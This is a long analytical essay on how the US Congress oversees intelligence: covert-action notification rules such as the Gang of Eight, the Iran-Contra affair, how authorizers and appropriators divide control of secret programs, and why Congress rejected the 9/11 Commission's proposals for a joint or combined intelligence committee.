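Representative Les Aspin of Wisconsin, a defense specialist, said that "false issues" such as leaks had distorted the debate in the CIA's favor. Lyon argued that members who spend years with access to secrets become "true believers" and approve whatever the agency proposes. If that is right, reporting only to the intelligence committees would leave the decision to the members most likely to become true believers. Term limits were meant to reduce this risk, but they also forced out members who had learned the subject.

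The committees receiving the reports put up little resistance to losing them. In March 1980, House Foreign Affairs gave up its reports by a voice vote, which is presumably why the Senate committee's report in May counted seven committees still receiving them. According to Snider, none of the six older committees publicly objected to losing its reports. The former Foreign Relations staff director offered a possible reason, calling members "established eunuchs" if they heard a short briefing and could not discuss it or follow it up.

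In return, Church and Jacob Javits, who by then led Foreign Relations, asked for and got a provision requiring the intelligence committees to alert other committees promptly to any intelligence matter that needed their attention. This gave Foreign Relations a way to learn about an operation like the one in Angola, but only if an intelligence committee first recognized the diplomatic problem.

### The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980

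Carter signed the new rules into law in October 1980. A House intelligence committee summary, *The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980*, describes them as an exchange in which Congress got detailed rules for reporting covert actions and the executive branch got fewer committees to report to.

The act required agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed," as the JCAE had been. This duty covered any "significant anticipated intelligence activity," so the committees would normally hear about a covert action before it began. They could object but had no veto. The duty applied to every part of the government, not only to the CIA as Hughes-Ryan had.

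In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States," however, the president could limit prior notice to the eight leaders who became known as the Gang of Eight.

The exception grew out of two operations in Iran. In January 1980, the CIA smuggled out six Americans who had been hiding with Canadian diplomats in Tehran. In April, a military mission to rescue the hostages at the American embassy failed in the desert. Hughes-Ryan was still in force, but Carter's officials told none of the committees about either operation until it was over. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood, but Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chair, did not. He suggested telling a smaller group next time so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know. On May 6, his committee adopted the Gang of Eight clause, which Senator Daniel Inouye had proposed.

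Congress therefore introduced the Gang of Eight partly to persuade presidents to tell eight people when they might otherwise tell nobody. For any operation, the limit to eight was supposed to be temporary. In the *Report to the Senate of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1981), Senator Walter Huddleston explains that the eight leaders would inform the full committees when they thought the time was right.

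The act also left a larger gap, because it did not settle when a president could withhold prior notice entirely. If a president did so, the law required a report "in a timely fashion" with the reasons for the delay. Huddleston believed the Constitution allowed a president to withhold notice only when there was no time to notify anyone. The executive branch claimed that the president's constitutional powers might justify it in other cases too.

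### What Iran-Contra tested

The first serious dispute under the act concerned how clearly an official had to describe an operation. In April 1984, the press reported that the CIA was involved in mining Nicaragua's harbors. Director William Casey said he had told both committees. Barry Goldwater and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who led the Senate committee, replied that if Casey had mentioned the mining, he had not drawn enough attention to it. Casey apologized grudgingly and agreed to attach to each finding a paper describing the planned activities and their risks.

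In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the CIA to help sell weapons to Iran, in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. He did not tell either committee or the Gang of Eight. That June, five months after the finding, Casey signed an agreement with the Senate committee promising to "make every reasonable effort" to report findings "as soon as practicable."

Congress learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. According to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the administration first denied the sales and then admitted that they were connected to secret aid for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, had used profits from the sales to supply the rebels at a time when Congress had banned such aid.

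Restoring the other six committees probably would not have changed this, because the number of recipients affects what Congress knows only if somebody makes a report. Reagan could legally have limited prior notice to eight trusted leaders, but he told none of them for ten months, and he is unlikely to have told eight committees instead. Carter had also withheld news of the Iran rescues from all of the committees, at a time when Hughes-Ryan entitled them to reports.

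Other committees might have had a slightly better chance of finding out, but only through their own sources. The Appropriations Committees had no budget request to review, because the contra money came from arms profits and private donors. The Armed Services Committees might have noticed that the missiles came from Army stocks if they had been tracking transfers to the CIA. A member of a foreign affairs committee might have heard about the sales while abroad, as Clark had learned about South Africa's role in Angola.

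In August 1986, after press reports about North's work for the contras, members of the House intelligence committee questioned him at the White House. He denied the reports, and later admitted under oath that he had misled them. The members had reason to suspect him, but they didn't have the documents that would have exposed the lie. Some CIA officers knew that North was organizing private support for the contras and deliberately kept it from the committees. An investigator inside the CIA with a duty to report to Congress might have helped more than another committee, but could not have investigated the White House staff who ran the operation.

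North also testified that he and Casey had wanted to use the arms profits to finance a private organization that could carry out future covert actions around the world. Casey had died by then and could not confirm or deny this. As North described it, the organization would have avoided reporting to Congress at all, so it would have made no difference whether the law required reports to eight committees or two.

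### Stronger duties, the same two committees

The special committees that investigated Iran-Contra rejected a joint intelligence committee and concentrated on the duty to report. They wanted presidents to notify Congress within 48 hours of approving any covert action, without exception. The Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations refused a fixed deadline. The Justice Department had already argued that "timely" notice gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to report.

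The two sides compromised in 1991. The law kept the word "timely," but Congress explained in the accompanying report that it meant "within a few days." Presidents could still claim a constitutional right to wait longer, which Congress could still dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* notes that presidents have successfully resisted a strict requirement to notify Congress before an operation or within 48 hours.

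Conner, in *Intelligence Oversight*, considers the 1991 act the first significant corrective legislation on intelligence oversight in more than a decade. The act defined covert action in law for the first time, required findings to be in writing, and banned retroactive findings and findings that authorized illegal acts. It also required presidents to identify any other agency, private group or foreign government taking part. In 1989, Congress had given the CIA an inspector general who reported to the intelligence committees as well as to the director.

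The committees still depended on what the CIA chose to tell them. In 1995, they learned that the agency had known for about four years of an allegation linking one of its Guatemalan sources to an American's death. Investigators did not find that the source was involved, and a White House board concluded that the failure to notify Congress was inadvertent. The agency nonetheless disciplined twelve employees. From 1996, it required its offices to review their operations regularly for problems that Congress should hear about, and the committees began receiving far more notices.

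Congress had two intelligence committees throughout these years, but what they learned varied greatly. They heard too little about the Nicaraguan mining, nothing about the Iran sales for ten months, and much more after 1996. Clearer duties, written records and penalties for not reporting seem to have mattered more than the number of committees informed, although leadership at the CIA and the White House also changed. The number may still matter, because members who never heard about an operation could not object to it, but the case provides no example after 1980 of an operation that six more committees would definitely have stopped.

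### Who gets told now

Presidents have sometimes told fewer people than the Gang of Eight. The Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* describes briefings on sensitive intelligence collection that go only to the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. No statute creates this smaller group, though the committees' leaders have generally accepted it. Congress tightened the reporting rules for covert actions in 2010 but kept the Gang of Eight option, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. A president who uses it must now give reasons in writing, and the other committee members must at least receive a general description of the finding.

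Military operations generally fall outside the covert action law, but a recent dispute over one raised the same questions. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iran. Republican congressional leaders knew in advance, but Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, said they learned of the attack only afterward. The White House said it had tried to call Democratic leaders too. Telling only one party would keep the group small, but it would leave out the members with the strongest motive to ask hard questions.

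In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, a few months after President Trump confirmed that he had authorized CIA operations in the country. The administration did not notify even the eight congressional leaders before the raid began. Trump defended the decision by saying that Congress tends to leak. Officials had made the same argument in 1980 against reporting to eight committees.

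## Who authorizes and who funds secret programs

The 1980 reform settled which committees would be told about covert actions but did not change who controls their funding. Congress still divides that control between authorizing and appropriations committees. Appropriators have more power over secret programs than the formal rules suggest, because agencies can't operate for long without an appropriation but have operated for years without an intelligence authorization.

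### Which committees have which programs

Intelligence is funded through two budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), along with the strategic work of agencies inside other departments, such as the National Security Agency. The Military Intelligence Program covers needs specific to the Pentagon. The two budgets overlap, since military money may also sustain or expand systems in the national program, and some programs have received money from both.

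Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The president requested $81.9 billion for 2027, the same as for 2026, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The two appropriated figures cover different years, so adding them doesn't give the total for either year.

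The table shows the main committees for each kind of program.

| Program | House authorizers | Senate authorizers | Appropriations subcommittees |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence | Mostly Defense |
| Military intelligence | Intelligence and Armed Services | Armed Services, with advice from Intelligence | Defense |
| Pentagon special access programs outside intelligence | Armed Services | Armed Services | Defense |
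| Nuclear warheads | Armed Services | Armed Services | Energy and Water |

In 2004, the Congressional Research Service found that five appropriations subcommittees in each chamber funded some part of intelligence. The intelligence offices of the FBI and the State, Energy, Homeland Security and Treasury Departments each got their money through the subcommittee that funded their parent department. But the House and Senate Defense subcommittees controlled nearly all intelligence spending, because they funded both the Pentagon agencies, which accounted for about 80 percent of it, and the CIA.

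The appropriations subcommittees that fund intelligence also fund the armed forces. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the chamber's bill, puts the total for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies at nearly $1.1 trillion. The request for national intelligence equals about 7 percent of that. A senator on the subcommittee can weigh spending on a satellite against spending on a submarine, which an intelligence committee can't do, but has much less time than that committee to examine the satellite program.

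The appropriators have also made sure they receive the notices that authorizers receive. In its defense bill for 2027, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) defined the "congressional intelligence committees" to include both Defense appropriations subcommittees, so any notice the bill requires for those committees would go to four panels. Some reports go only to the appropriators. The 2026 defense spending bill before Congress required the Pentagon to keep sending the two Defense subcommittees a classified quarterly report on matters listed in the bill's secret annex.

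### Who hears of special access programs

A special access program limits access more strictly than its classification level would normally require. The Pentagon uses such programs to protect weapons under development, military operations and some intelligence work. Under Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Defense must report to Congress each year the total budget requested for these programs, with a short description of each major one, its milestones and its costs. The Pentagon can't start a new program until 30 days after it has notified the "defense committees." These are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each chamber and the Defense appropriations subcommittees, but not the intelligence committees.

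The secretary can waive parts of these reports, case by case, after judging that including the information would harm national security. Officials call a program with such a waiver a waived program. The secretary must still give the omitted information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. That is eight people counting only the full committees, and up to twelve if different members lead the subcommittees.

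This group is about the size of the Gang of Eight, but its members lead the defense and appropriations committees rather than the parties or the intelligence committees. Two equally secret projects could therefore be reported to entirely different members of Congress if the president had called one a covert action and the Pentagon had called the other a special access program.

Under a waiver, the other members of Armed Services still vote to authorize the program's money, and the House and Senate still vote to appropriate it, usually as part of a larger sum with an uninformative name. Most members don't know what they are approving, just as most didn't when they funded the atomic bomb.

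Intelligence agencies have their own equivalent of special access programs, called controlled access programs, which they report to the intelligence committees. A separate statute, similar to the one for the Pentagon, covers special access programs in the nuclear weapons complex.

### How appropriators can act alone

Section 504 of the National Security Act limits intelligence agencies to "specifically authorized" money, which in principle gives authorizers and appropriators each a veto over intelligence spending. But section 504 is an ordinary law, so a later law can satisfy or suspend it. Defense appropriations acts regularly satisfy it with a clause that deems their intelligence money specifically authorized until Congress enacts that year's intelligence authorization. The stopgap laws that keep the government open between budgets usually waive the requirement.

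Suppose the intelligence committees refuse to authorize the $300 million satellite from the earlier example, but the appropriators fund it in full. If Congress enacts the intelligence bill, the deeming clause expires and the refusal stops any further spending. If the bill isn't enacted, the clause remains in force and the agency can spend all $300 million. The authorizers' refusal therefore has legal effect only if both chambers pass their bill and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The appropriators don't face this risk when they refuse, because if they provide no money, there is none to deem authorized.

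For a long time this hardly mattered. Congress passed its first annual intelligence authorization in 1978 and another every year until 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Authorization Legislation*. It then passed none for several years.

| Fiscal years | What happened to the intelligence authorization |
|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | Congress enacted none |
| 2010 | Became law in October 2010, a week after the fiscal year ended |
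| 2011–2017 | Became law each year, but after the fiscal year had begun |
| 2018–2020 | One act in December 2019 covered all three years |
| 2021–2025 | Became law each year, but after the fiscal year had begun |
| 2026 | Became law on December 18, 2025, eleven weeks into the fiscal year |

The Congressional Research Service (2009) attributed the first gap to members' unwillingness to compromise, with one another or with the White House, on issues they considered important. In the best-known dispute, over torture, Congress passed an authorization for 2008 that would have limited CIA interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. The agencies kept operating because the clauses in the appropriations acts met the legal requirement.

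Since then, Congress has never finished an intelligence authorization before the fiscal year began, so agencies start every year on the appropriators' authority alone and spend for months before the authorizers' figures arrive.

The intelligence committees have made their authorization bill more likely to pass by attaching it to larger bills. The 2026 act is one of eight divisions of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the annual defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. But this makes the intelligence committees depend on a bill that the Armed Services committees lead. The House committee approved its 2027 version in July (Vance, 2026, *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*), and the Senate committee reported its own on August 5.

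Without an authorization act, the intelligence committees can still hold hearings, and standing law still entitles them to information, but they lose the power to give agencies new binding orders. For instance, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2027 bill would require reports on any novel use of AI before an intelligence agency deploys it. If the bill failed, the committee could ask for those reports, but the agencies would have no new legal duty to provide them. During the first gap, members put the most pressing intelligence questions into defense bills, which the Congressional Research Service notes are mainly about the Pentagon.

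Appropriations also run late. In 2025, funding for the Pentagon lapsed for 42 days, and a stopgap law then ran until January 30, 2026, so the intelligence authorization came before the full-year defense appropriation. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that the department began the year with $382.4 billion in unspent, uncommitted money from earlier acts, which it could use for the purposes in those acts. In mid-November 2026, six weeks into fiscal year 2027, the defense bill of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still a draft.

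A committee that relies on an annual vote to control a program has less power if the program can spend money left over from earlier years. Congress has limited this problem at the CIA. Under the 2026 spending bill, most of the agency's money would expire at the end of the fiscal year. Money for covert action and advanced research would last one more year, and money for buildings would last two more years.

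### The satellite that senators couldn't cancel

The best-known secret program to survive opposition from its authorizers was a satellite program. In December 2004, Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate that he had refused to sign the final version of the 2005 intelligence authorization. Three Democratic colleagues, Richard Durbin, Carl Levin and Ron Wyden, had also refused. Rockefeller objected to one very expensive program, which secrecy rules prevented him from naming. He said the Senate had voted two years in a row to end it but had lost each time in negotiations with the House.

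A few days later, the *Washington Post* identified the program as a stealth satellite, designed to be hard for other countries to detect and track. Its projected cost had reportedly risen from about $5 billion to $9.5 billion. According to the newspaper, the appropriators of both chambers and the House intelligence committee supported the satellite. In 2007, news organizations reported that Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had canceled it.

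Rockefeller's speech is good evidence that some senators tried and failed to end a costly program. Journalists reported the program's identity and price from sources the public can't check. The claim that appropriators simply overrode the intelligence committees is weaker still. By Rockefeller's account, the final authorization act fully approved the program's money, so the appropriators didn't need the deeming clause. The Senate intelligence committee had lost to its House counterpart as well as to the appropriators.

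If the Senate intelligence committee had also controlled appropriations, it could have left the satellite out of the Senate's spending bill without persuading any other senators on Appropriations. But it would still have had to negotiate with a House committee that wanted the satellite and would also have controlled appropriations. Combining the powers would therefore have removed Senate Appropriations as a defender of the program and strengthened the House committee, which also defended it. The public record doesn't show whether the program would have ended sooner.

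The case also gives reason not to assume that a second check will favor restraint. The appropriators, who were the second check here, reportedly wanted to keep the satellite. In the 2026 dispute over nuclear warheads, by contrast, House Appropriations proposed a large cut. A second committee gives a program's opponents another chance to stop it only if that committee's refusal is enough to block the funding.

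### When authorizers wrote the spending bills

Congress once tried combining the powers to authorize and to fund on a large scale. The House began in 1878 by letting its Commerce Committee bypass the Appropriations Committee with the rivers and harbors bill. By 1885, authorizing committees in the House controlled eight of the 14 annual spending bills. The Senate moved seven bills to its authorizing committees in 1899. The House returned all its spending bills to Appropriations in 1920, and the Senate did the same in 1922.

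This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on combined committees, because the chambers moved some bills and left others. Congressional Research Service lists show that the chambers also made different choices.

| Spending bill | House, 1885–1920 | Senate, 1899–1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, Army, Indian affairs, Military Academy, Navy, Post Office | Authorizers | Authorizers |
| Rivers and harbors | Authorizers | Authorizers (since 1826) |
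| Consular and diplomatic | Authorizers | Appropriations |
| Pensions | Appropriations | Authorizers |
| Fortifications, District of Columbia, central administration, sundry civil, deficiencies | Appropriations | Appropriations |

The obvious test is whether spending grew faster in the bills that moved than in those that stayed. In a hypothetical example, spending grows by 60 percent over a decade in the first group and by 40 percent in the second. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the move added 20 percentage points to the first group's growth.

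Scholars disagree about what the real figures show. According to the Congressional Research Service, Charles Stewart's 1989 book on House budget reform and a 1987 study by the political scientists David Brady and Mark Morgan both found that the transfers contributed to higher spending. Brady and Morgan examined both the 1885 change and its reversal in 1919 and 1920, which allows a test in each direction. Stewart argued that wars and the economy also pushed spending up. Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins took the opposing view in a 1991 book. They generally see committees as agents of the majority party. If they are right, a party that wants to spend more will do so under either arrangement. The Congressional Research Service gives no estimate of the size of the effect.

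A simple comparison probably couldn't settle the question, because members didn't pick at random which bills to move. Many House members thought Appropriations cared too much about saving money and too little about their districts, and some wanted to weaken its chair, Samuel Randall. A House that took the rivers and harbors bill away from a stingy committee probably wanted more dredging, and might have forced the committee to fund it even without the transfer. The demand for dredging could then have caused both the transfer and the spending.

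Events also affected the two groups differently. The House had moved the Army and Navy bills to authorizing committees before the Spanish-American War of 1898 and a long naval buildup, whose costs would make the authorizers look extravagant. But it left pensions with Appropriations while Congress was greatly expanding payments to Civil War veterans, which would make the appropriators look extravagant too.

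The reversal is even harder to interpret. Federal spending rose from about $700 million before the First World War to $18.5 billion in 1919, and it was bound to fall afterward. In 1921, Congress also created the Bureau of the Budget and made the president responsible for proposing a single budget. A drop in spending after 1920 could have resulted from peace, the new budget process or the return of the bills to Appropriations.

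The pension and diplomatic bills allow a cleaner comparison. Between 1899 and 1920, appropriators handled the pension bill in the House and authorizers handled it in the Senate, while the roles were reversed for the diplomatic bill. A researcher could compare what each chamber proposed for the same bill in the same year, which would hold wars and the economy constant. The Senate might tend to spend more for reasons unrelated to its committees, but the gap between the chambers before 1899 would help measure that tendency.

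Even a perfect estimate for 1885 would be a poor guide to secret programs. The House transfers spread spending among many committees, each with reason to enlarge its own bill and none responsible for the total. A combined intelligence committee would take one subject out of a system that otherwise remained centralized, so its effect on total spending would probably be smaller. The House transfers also generally moved programs but left administrative salaries with Appropriations. The Military Affairs Committee funded the Army, for example, while Appropriations still paid the War Department's civilian staff. A combined intelligence committee would fund both programs and administrative salaries.

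In the nineteenth century, authorizing laws were usually permanent and broad, and agencies got their detailed instructions from the yearly spending bill. A committee that took over the spending bill therefore gained control it had lacked. Modern authorizers already write detailed instructions and recommend amounts every year or every few years. The nineteenth-century spending bills were also public, unlike a classified annex.

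Congress still combines the two powers in some cases. The committees that write the laws for Social Security, Medicare and similar benefits also largely control spending on them, and such benefits made up about 57 percent of federal spending in 2003. In a recent case closer to secret programs, the Armed Services Committees wrote about $150 billion in defense spending directly into a 2025 budget law through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster. The administration wanted to fund part of its 2027 defense request outside the annual bills too, but the Senate Appropriations Committee put nearly $69 billion of that part into its own bill. The committee said it did this to make the funding stable and predictable, and the move also kept the money under the appropriators' yearly control.

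### The case for one committee with both powers

Supporters of a committee that both authorizes and funds programs, as the 9/11 Commission proposed, start by arguing that authorizing committees are weak. Their best evidence is the years in which Congress passed no authorization act. Agencies can wait out an authorizing committee because its bill may never pass, but they need the appropriations bill to pay their staff.

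Yet a bill that must pass also gives the president leverage. If the 2008 limits on interrogation had been in the only bill that funded the CIA, Bush could still have vetoed it. Congress would then have had to choose between dropping the limits and letting the agency's money run out, and many members would have feared being blamed for a lapse in funding. A combined committee could win more of these disputes than today's authorizers do, but it would also turn some of them into funding crises.

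A second argument for a combined committee is that it could compare a satellite with the spies or analysts the same money would buy. The Defense subcommittees may favor what commanders want, and the other subcommittees mostly see the needs of their own departments. Agencies can also receive conflicting instructions from authorizers and appropriators. Senator Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, then the senior Democrat on the Senate's Defense subcommittee, replied in 2004 that the link to defense was valuable. He said the subcommittee reviewed the advice of both Armed Services and Intelligence, and could remove duplication while protecting soldiers' need for intelligence.

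Inouye was defending his own subcommittee's power, but he had a point about tradeoffs. Under the defense bill, money cut from a failing satellite can go to a ship, whereas if intelligence had a separate bill with its own limit, the money would probably go to another intelligence program. The better arrangement depends on whether the larger danger is the military crowding out national intelligence or intelligence programs never having to compete with anything else.

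Opponents also predicted in 2004 that a combined committee would spend more, because Congress couldn't publicly enforce a ceiling on a secret total. This objection has become weaker since a 2007 law required the government to publish the total appropriation for national intelligence after each fiscal year ends. The intelligence authorization for 2010 required it to publish the total request too. To enforce a ceiling during a vote, Congress would also have to publish the total in the bill itself, which would be a modest further step.

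The loss of a second check is more serious, because colleagues would have no other informed recommendation to compare with the committee's. The commission tried to limit this danger by reserving four seats for members of Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Judiciary and the Defense appropriations subcommittee. On a committee of seven or nine, those members would bring a lot of outside experience, but they would still be voting on one bill. If they came to sympathize with the program, no other panel would be responsible for questioning its budget. Today's appropriators must fit intelligence under the same limit as everything else in the defense bill, so they have reason to look for cuts even when they like a program.

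Congress could fix part of the authorizers' weakness without combining anything. The appropriators could narrow the deeming clause so that it covered each program only up to the amount in the intelligence committees' latest reported annexes. A refusal by the intelligence committees would then take effect even if their own bill was not enacted. Programs would still need consent from both the authorizers and the appropriators, but two small committees could block a program without a separate vote by either chamber. The appropriators would also have to give up an advantage, which they have shown little interest in doing. Their 2026 bill forbade officials to create a new account for the national intelligence budget, and such an account might make a separate intelligence appropriation easier.

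In 2004 the Senate rejected a transfer of intelligence appropriations by 74 votes to 23. If the Senate had approved it and the House had kept its existing committees, negotiators would have had to reconcile a Senate intelligence bill with House bills that divided the same money among defense, law enforcement and diplomacy. A similar mismatch arose after 1920, when the House returned its spending bills to the Appropriations Committee and rearranged them by department, but the Senate kept the old arrangement. This caused trouble almost immediately, and within two years the Senate had followed the House.

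## Proposals for a joint intelligence committee and why Congress refused them

In July 2004, the 9/11 Commission offered Congress two designs. One was the transfer of appropriations that the Senate rejected that October. The other was a joint intelligence committee, which senators did not vote on, although members of Congress and official inquiries had been proposing one for more than half a century.

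### Joint committee proposals before 2004

*A Joint Committee on Intelligence and Alternatives* (Kaiser, 2006) traces the idea of a joint intelligence committee to a resolution of April 1948, a year after Congress created the CIA. Most later proposals also came before 1976, while neither chamber had an intelligence committee, so a joint committee would have been Congress's first full-time overseer of intelligence. Since 1977 each chamber has had its own, and a joint committee would have replaced two overseers with one. An argument that supported the early proposals may therefore not support the later ones.

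Senator Mike Mansfield, a Montana Democrat, had more than 30 cosponsors for his version in 1955. That year the second Hoover Commission, which was studying the organization of the executive branch, also recommended a joint committee. President Eisenhower opposed the idea, and so did most of the senior senators who already oversaw the CIA informally. One of them, Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts, told the Senate that the agency's officials were willing to answer questions, but he would rather not know some of the answers. In April 1956 the Senate defeated Mansfield's resolution 59 to 27, and several of his cosponsors voted against it. The sparse record of CIA briefings from those years suggests that Mansfield was right that informal oversight was inadequate.

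In 1975, a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller found that the CIA had illegally opened Americans' mail and collected files on dissidents. It recommended that a joint committee take over oversight of the agency from the Armed Services Committees. The findings were good evidence that the existing overseers were too weak, but they didn't show that one committee for both chambers would be better than one in each. Over the next two years, Congress created a separate committee in each chamber.

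The Tower Commission, a three-member board that President Reagan appointed after the Iran-Contra affair, examined the National Security Council and its staff. In 1987 it suggested that Congress consider replacing the two intelligence committees with a joint one that had a small staff. Its members reasoned that so many people in Congress learned about covert actions that presidents had an excuse not to consult it. But they reported that former cabinet officials thought Congress was no more to blame for leaks than the executive branch. Reagan had not told even the Gang of Eight, so Iran-Contra was a poor example of large committees deterring a president from consulting Congress.

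The congressional committees that investigated the same affair were divided on the remedy. According to Kaiser, the majority opposed a joint committee and the minority supported one. Both groups had the same documents and testimony, so their disagreement must have come largely from their views of Congress and the presidency.

### What the 9/11 Commission proposed

The ten members of the 9/11 Commission had the broader task of explaining how the attacks of September 11, 2001, had succeeded and how to prevent others. They called congressional oversight of intelligence and counterterrorism "dysfunctional" in *Unity of Effort in the Congress*, the part of their report that dealt with committees. They thought the intelligence committees lacked power and influence, and that "tinkering" with them would not be enough. They recommended that Congress create either a joint committee modeled on the JCAE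 or a committee in each chamber that both authorized and appropriated.

Whichever design Congress chose, the commissioners wanted seven or nine members from each chamber, serving indefinitely, with the majority party holding at most one more seat than the minority. A resolution would define the committee's powers and give it subpoena power. Its staff would be nonpartisan and work for the whole committee. The committee would report problems with intelligence to every member of the House and Senate. One subcommittee would handle only oversight, free of the "consuming responsibility" of the budget.

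A joint committee would stop the House and Senate panels from giving an agency conflicting instructions, while a combined committee would stop the agency from going around its authorizers to the appropriators. Copying the JCAE exactly would therefore not have solved the second problem, which worried the commissioners most.

The commissioners later described the joint committee in different ways at a November 2007 hearing, published as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence Activities* (2009). Tim Roemer, a former Indiana congressman, wrote in his statement that it would merge the two chambers' authorizing committees. Lee Hamilton, the commission's vice chair, said it would "of course" have budget power. His version would have let 14 to 18 members write the intelligence laws and budget for both chambers, more power than the JCAE ever had. The Congressional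 Research Service noted that the commission had given no further details to support its choice of the JCAE as a model.

### Did committee structure contribute to the attacks?

The 9/11 Commission examined the agencies' failures in great detail but the committees much less closely. In its history of the 1990s, it found that the intelligence committees were as unprepared for new threats as the agencies were, and that Congress "took too little action to address institutional weaknesses." This is evidence that Congress performed badly, but not that a different set of committees would have performed better.

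The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) also contains a rival explanation. As far as the commission could determine, no polling organization in 2000 or the first eight months of 2001 thought terrorism was on the public's mind enough to ask about it in a major national survey. Congress and the press also paid it little attention. Members of a single powerful committee would have had the same voters and read the same newspapers, so they might have neglected it too.

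The commissioners relied heavily on interviews for their claim that oversight was dysfunctional. Hamilton said in 2007 that members of both parties had repeatedly used the word "dysfunctional" when he and the commission's chair, Thomas Kean, asked them how well they were doing. Two senators told him that they had spent about five or ten minutes on the intelligence budget in the Appropriations Committee in an entire year. Legislators have little reason to exaggerate their own neglect, so this testimony deserves some weight, even though the commission didn't name its sources.

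But the commissioners heard mostly one side. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record (2004), Senators Ted Stevens, Daniel Inouye and Robert Byrd, the most senior appropriators for defense and intelligence, said that nobody from the commission had interviewed them. Scott Lilly, a former Democratic staff director of House Appropriations, wrote in the Center for American Progress' *Taking the Right Steps to Improve Intelligence Oversight* that the commission had held no hearings on its proposals for Congress and had not sought opposing views. He added that the appropriators had a team of investigators who audited intelligence programs, which the commissioners might have wanted to keep if they had known about it. All four men were defending a committee they had worked for, but they were in a good position to know whether the commission had consulted them.

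The commission's case would have been much stronger with an example of the intelligence committees demanding a useful reform before 2001 and another committee blocking it. Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, came closest. He told the Senate that his committee had tried to fix many of the problems the commission later identified, but many of its suggestions had ended up "on the cutting-room floor" in Appropriations or Armed Services. He didn't name any of the suggestions, perhaps because they were classified. His House counterpart, Porter Goss, rejected the charge that the committees were weak. According to PBS's *congressional committees role in overseeing intelligence failures*, he pointed to 62 oversight hearings in the Congress then in session, though that doesn't show what his committee had done before the attacks.

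### What the Senate did instead

On September 7, 2004, Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to carry out all of the commission's recommendations. The Senate moved quickly on the ones that applied to the executive branch, and on October 6 it voted 96 to 2 to create a national intelligence director. It dealt with its own committees in a separate resolution, S.Res. 445, which Mitch McConnell and Harry Reid had drafted after leading a working group of 22 senators. The resolution included neither of the commission's designs. Inouye said there was "virtually no support" in the Senate for a joint committee.

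McCain offered an amendment to give the intelligence committee control over intelligence appropriations. Kean and Hamilton endorsed it, but McCain predicted it would lose. The Senate rejected it the next day, 74 to 23. Republicans opposed it 32 to 18 and Democrats 41 to 5, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 200*, and the one independent also voted no.

Senators agreed to a weaker measure, a new subcommittee on intelligence inside the Appropriations Committee. Kean had said this would be within the spirit of the commission's recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res.445* (2004), Appropriations was to reorganize into 13 subcommittees, including this one, as soon as possible after the new Congress met in January 2005. The Senate passed the resolution on October 9, with McCain, Lieberman, Susan Collins and three others voting against it, the Congressional Record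 shows.

The Appropriations Committee never set up the subcommittee. By February, the idea was "all but dead," according to Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas*. A Senate resolution binds a committee only if the Senate is willing to enforce it, and few senators wanted another fight with the people who funded their states' projects.

The table compares other parts of the commission's plan with what each chamber had done by early 2005.

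| Commission's recommendation | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine members | Cut from 17 to 15 | Roughly twice the recommended number |
| No term limits | Adopted | Kept its limits |
| Majority of at most one seat | Already its practice | Widened the majority from two seats to three |
| Nonpartisan staff serving the whole committee | Gave each member a personal aide on the staff | Kept separate party staffs |
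| Subcommittee for oversight | Adopted | Adopted |

In February 2007, Jay Rockefeller, by then the Senate intelligence committee's chair, tried to get some of the benefits of a combined committee by agreement. He and the leaders of Appropriations signed a memorandum that let each committee's staff attend the other's intelligence hearings and members see the other's classified annex before a vote. Nine months later, Christopher Bond, the vice chair, reported that the agreement had failed. Appropriations had invited one intelligence committee staffer to one meeting, and the intelligence committee's leaders had seen the appropriators' figures only just before the vote, too late to influence them.

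### The House and its oversight panel

House leaders rejected both of the commission's designs. When Roll Call asked Peter Hoekstra, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House intelligence committee, about giving his committee control of appropriations, he replied, "That ain't gonna happen. I mean, get real." He thought every other committee with important work would demand the same power. He preferred changes that party leaders could make without taking anything from another committee. Four Republicans who joined the intelligence committee had to give up their other committees, and leaders added a third member who also sat on Appropriations.

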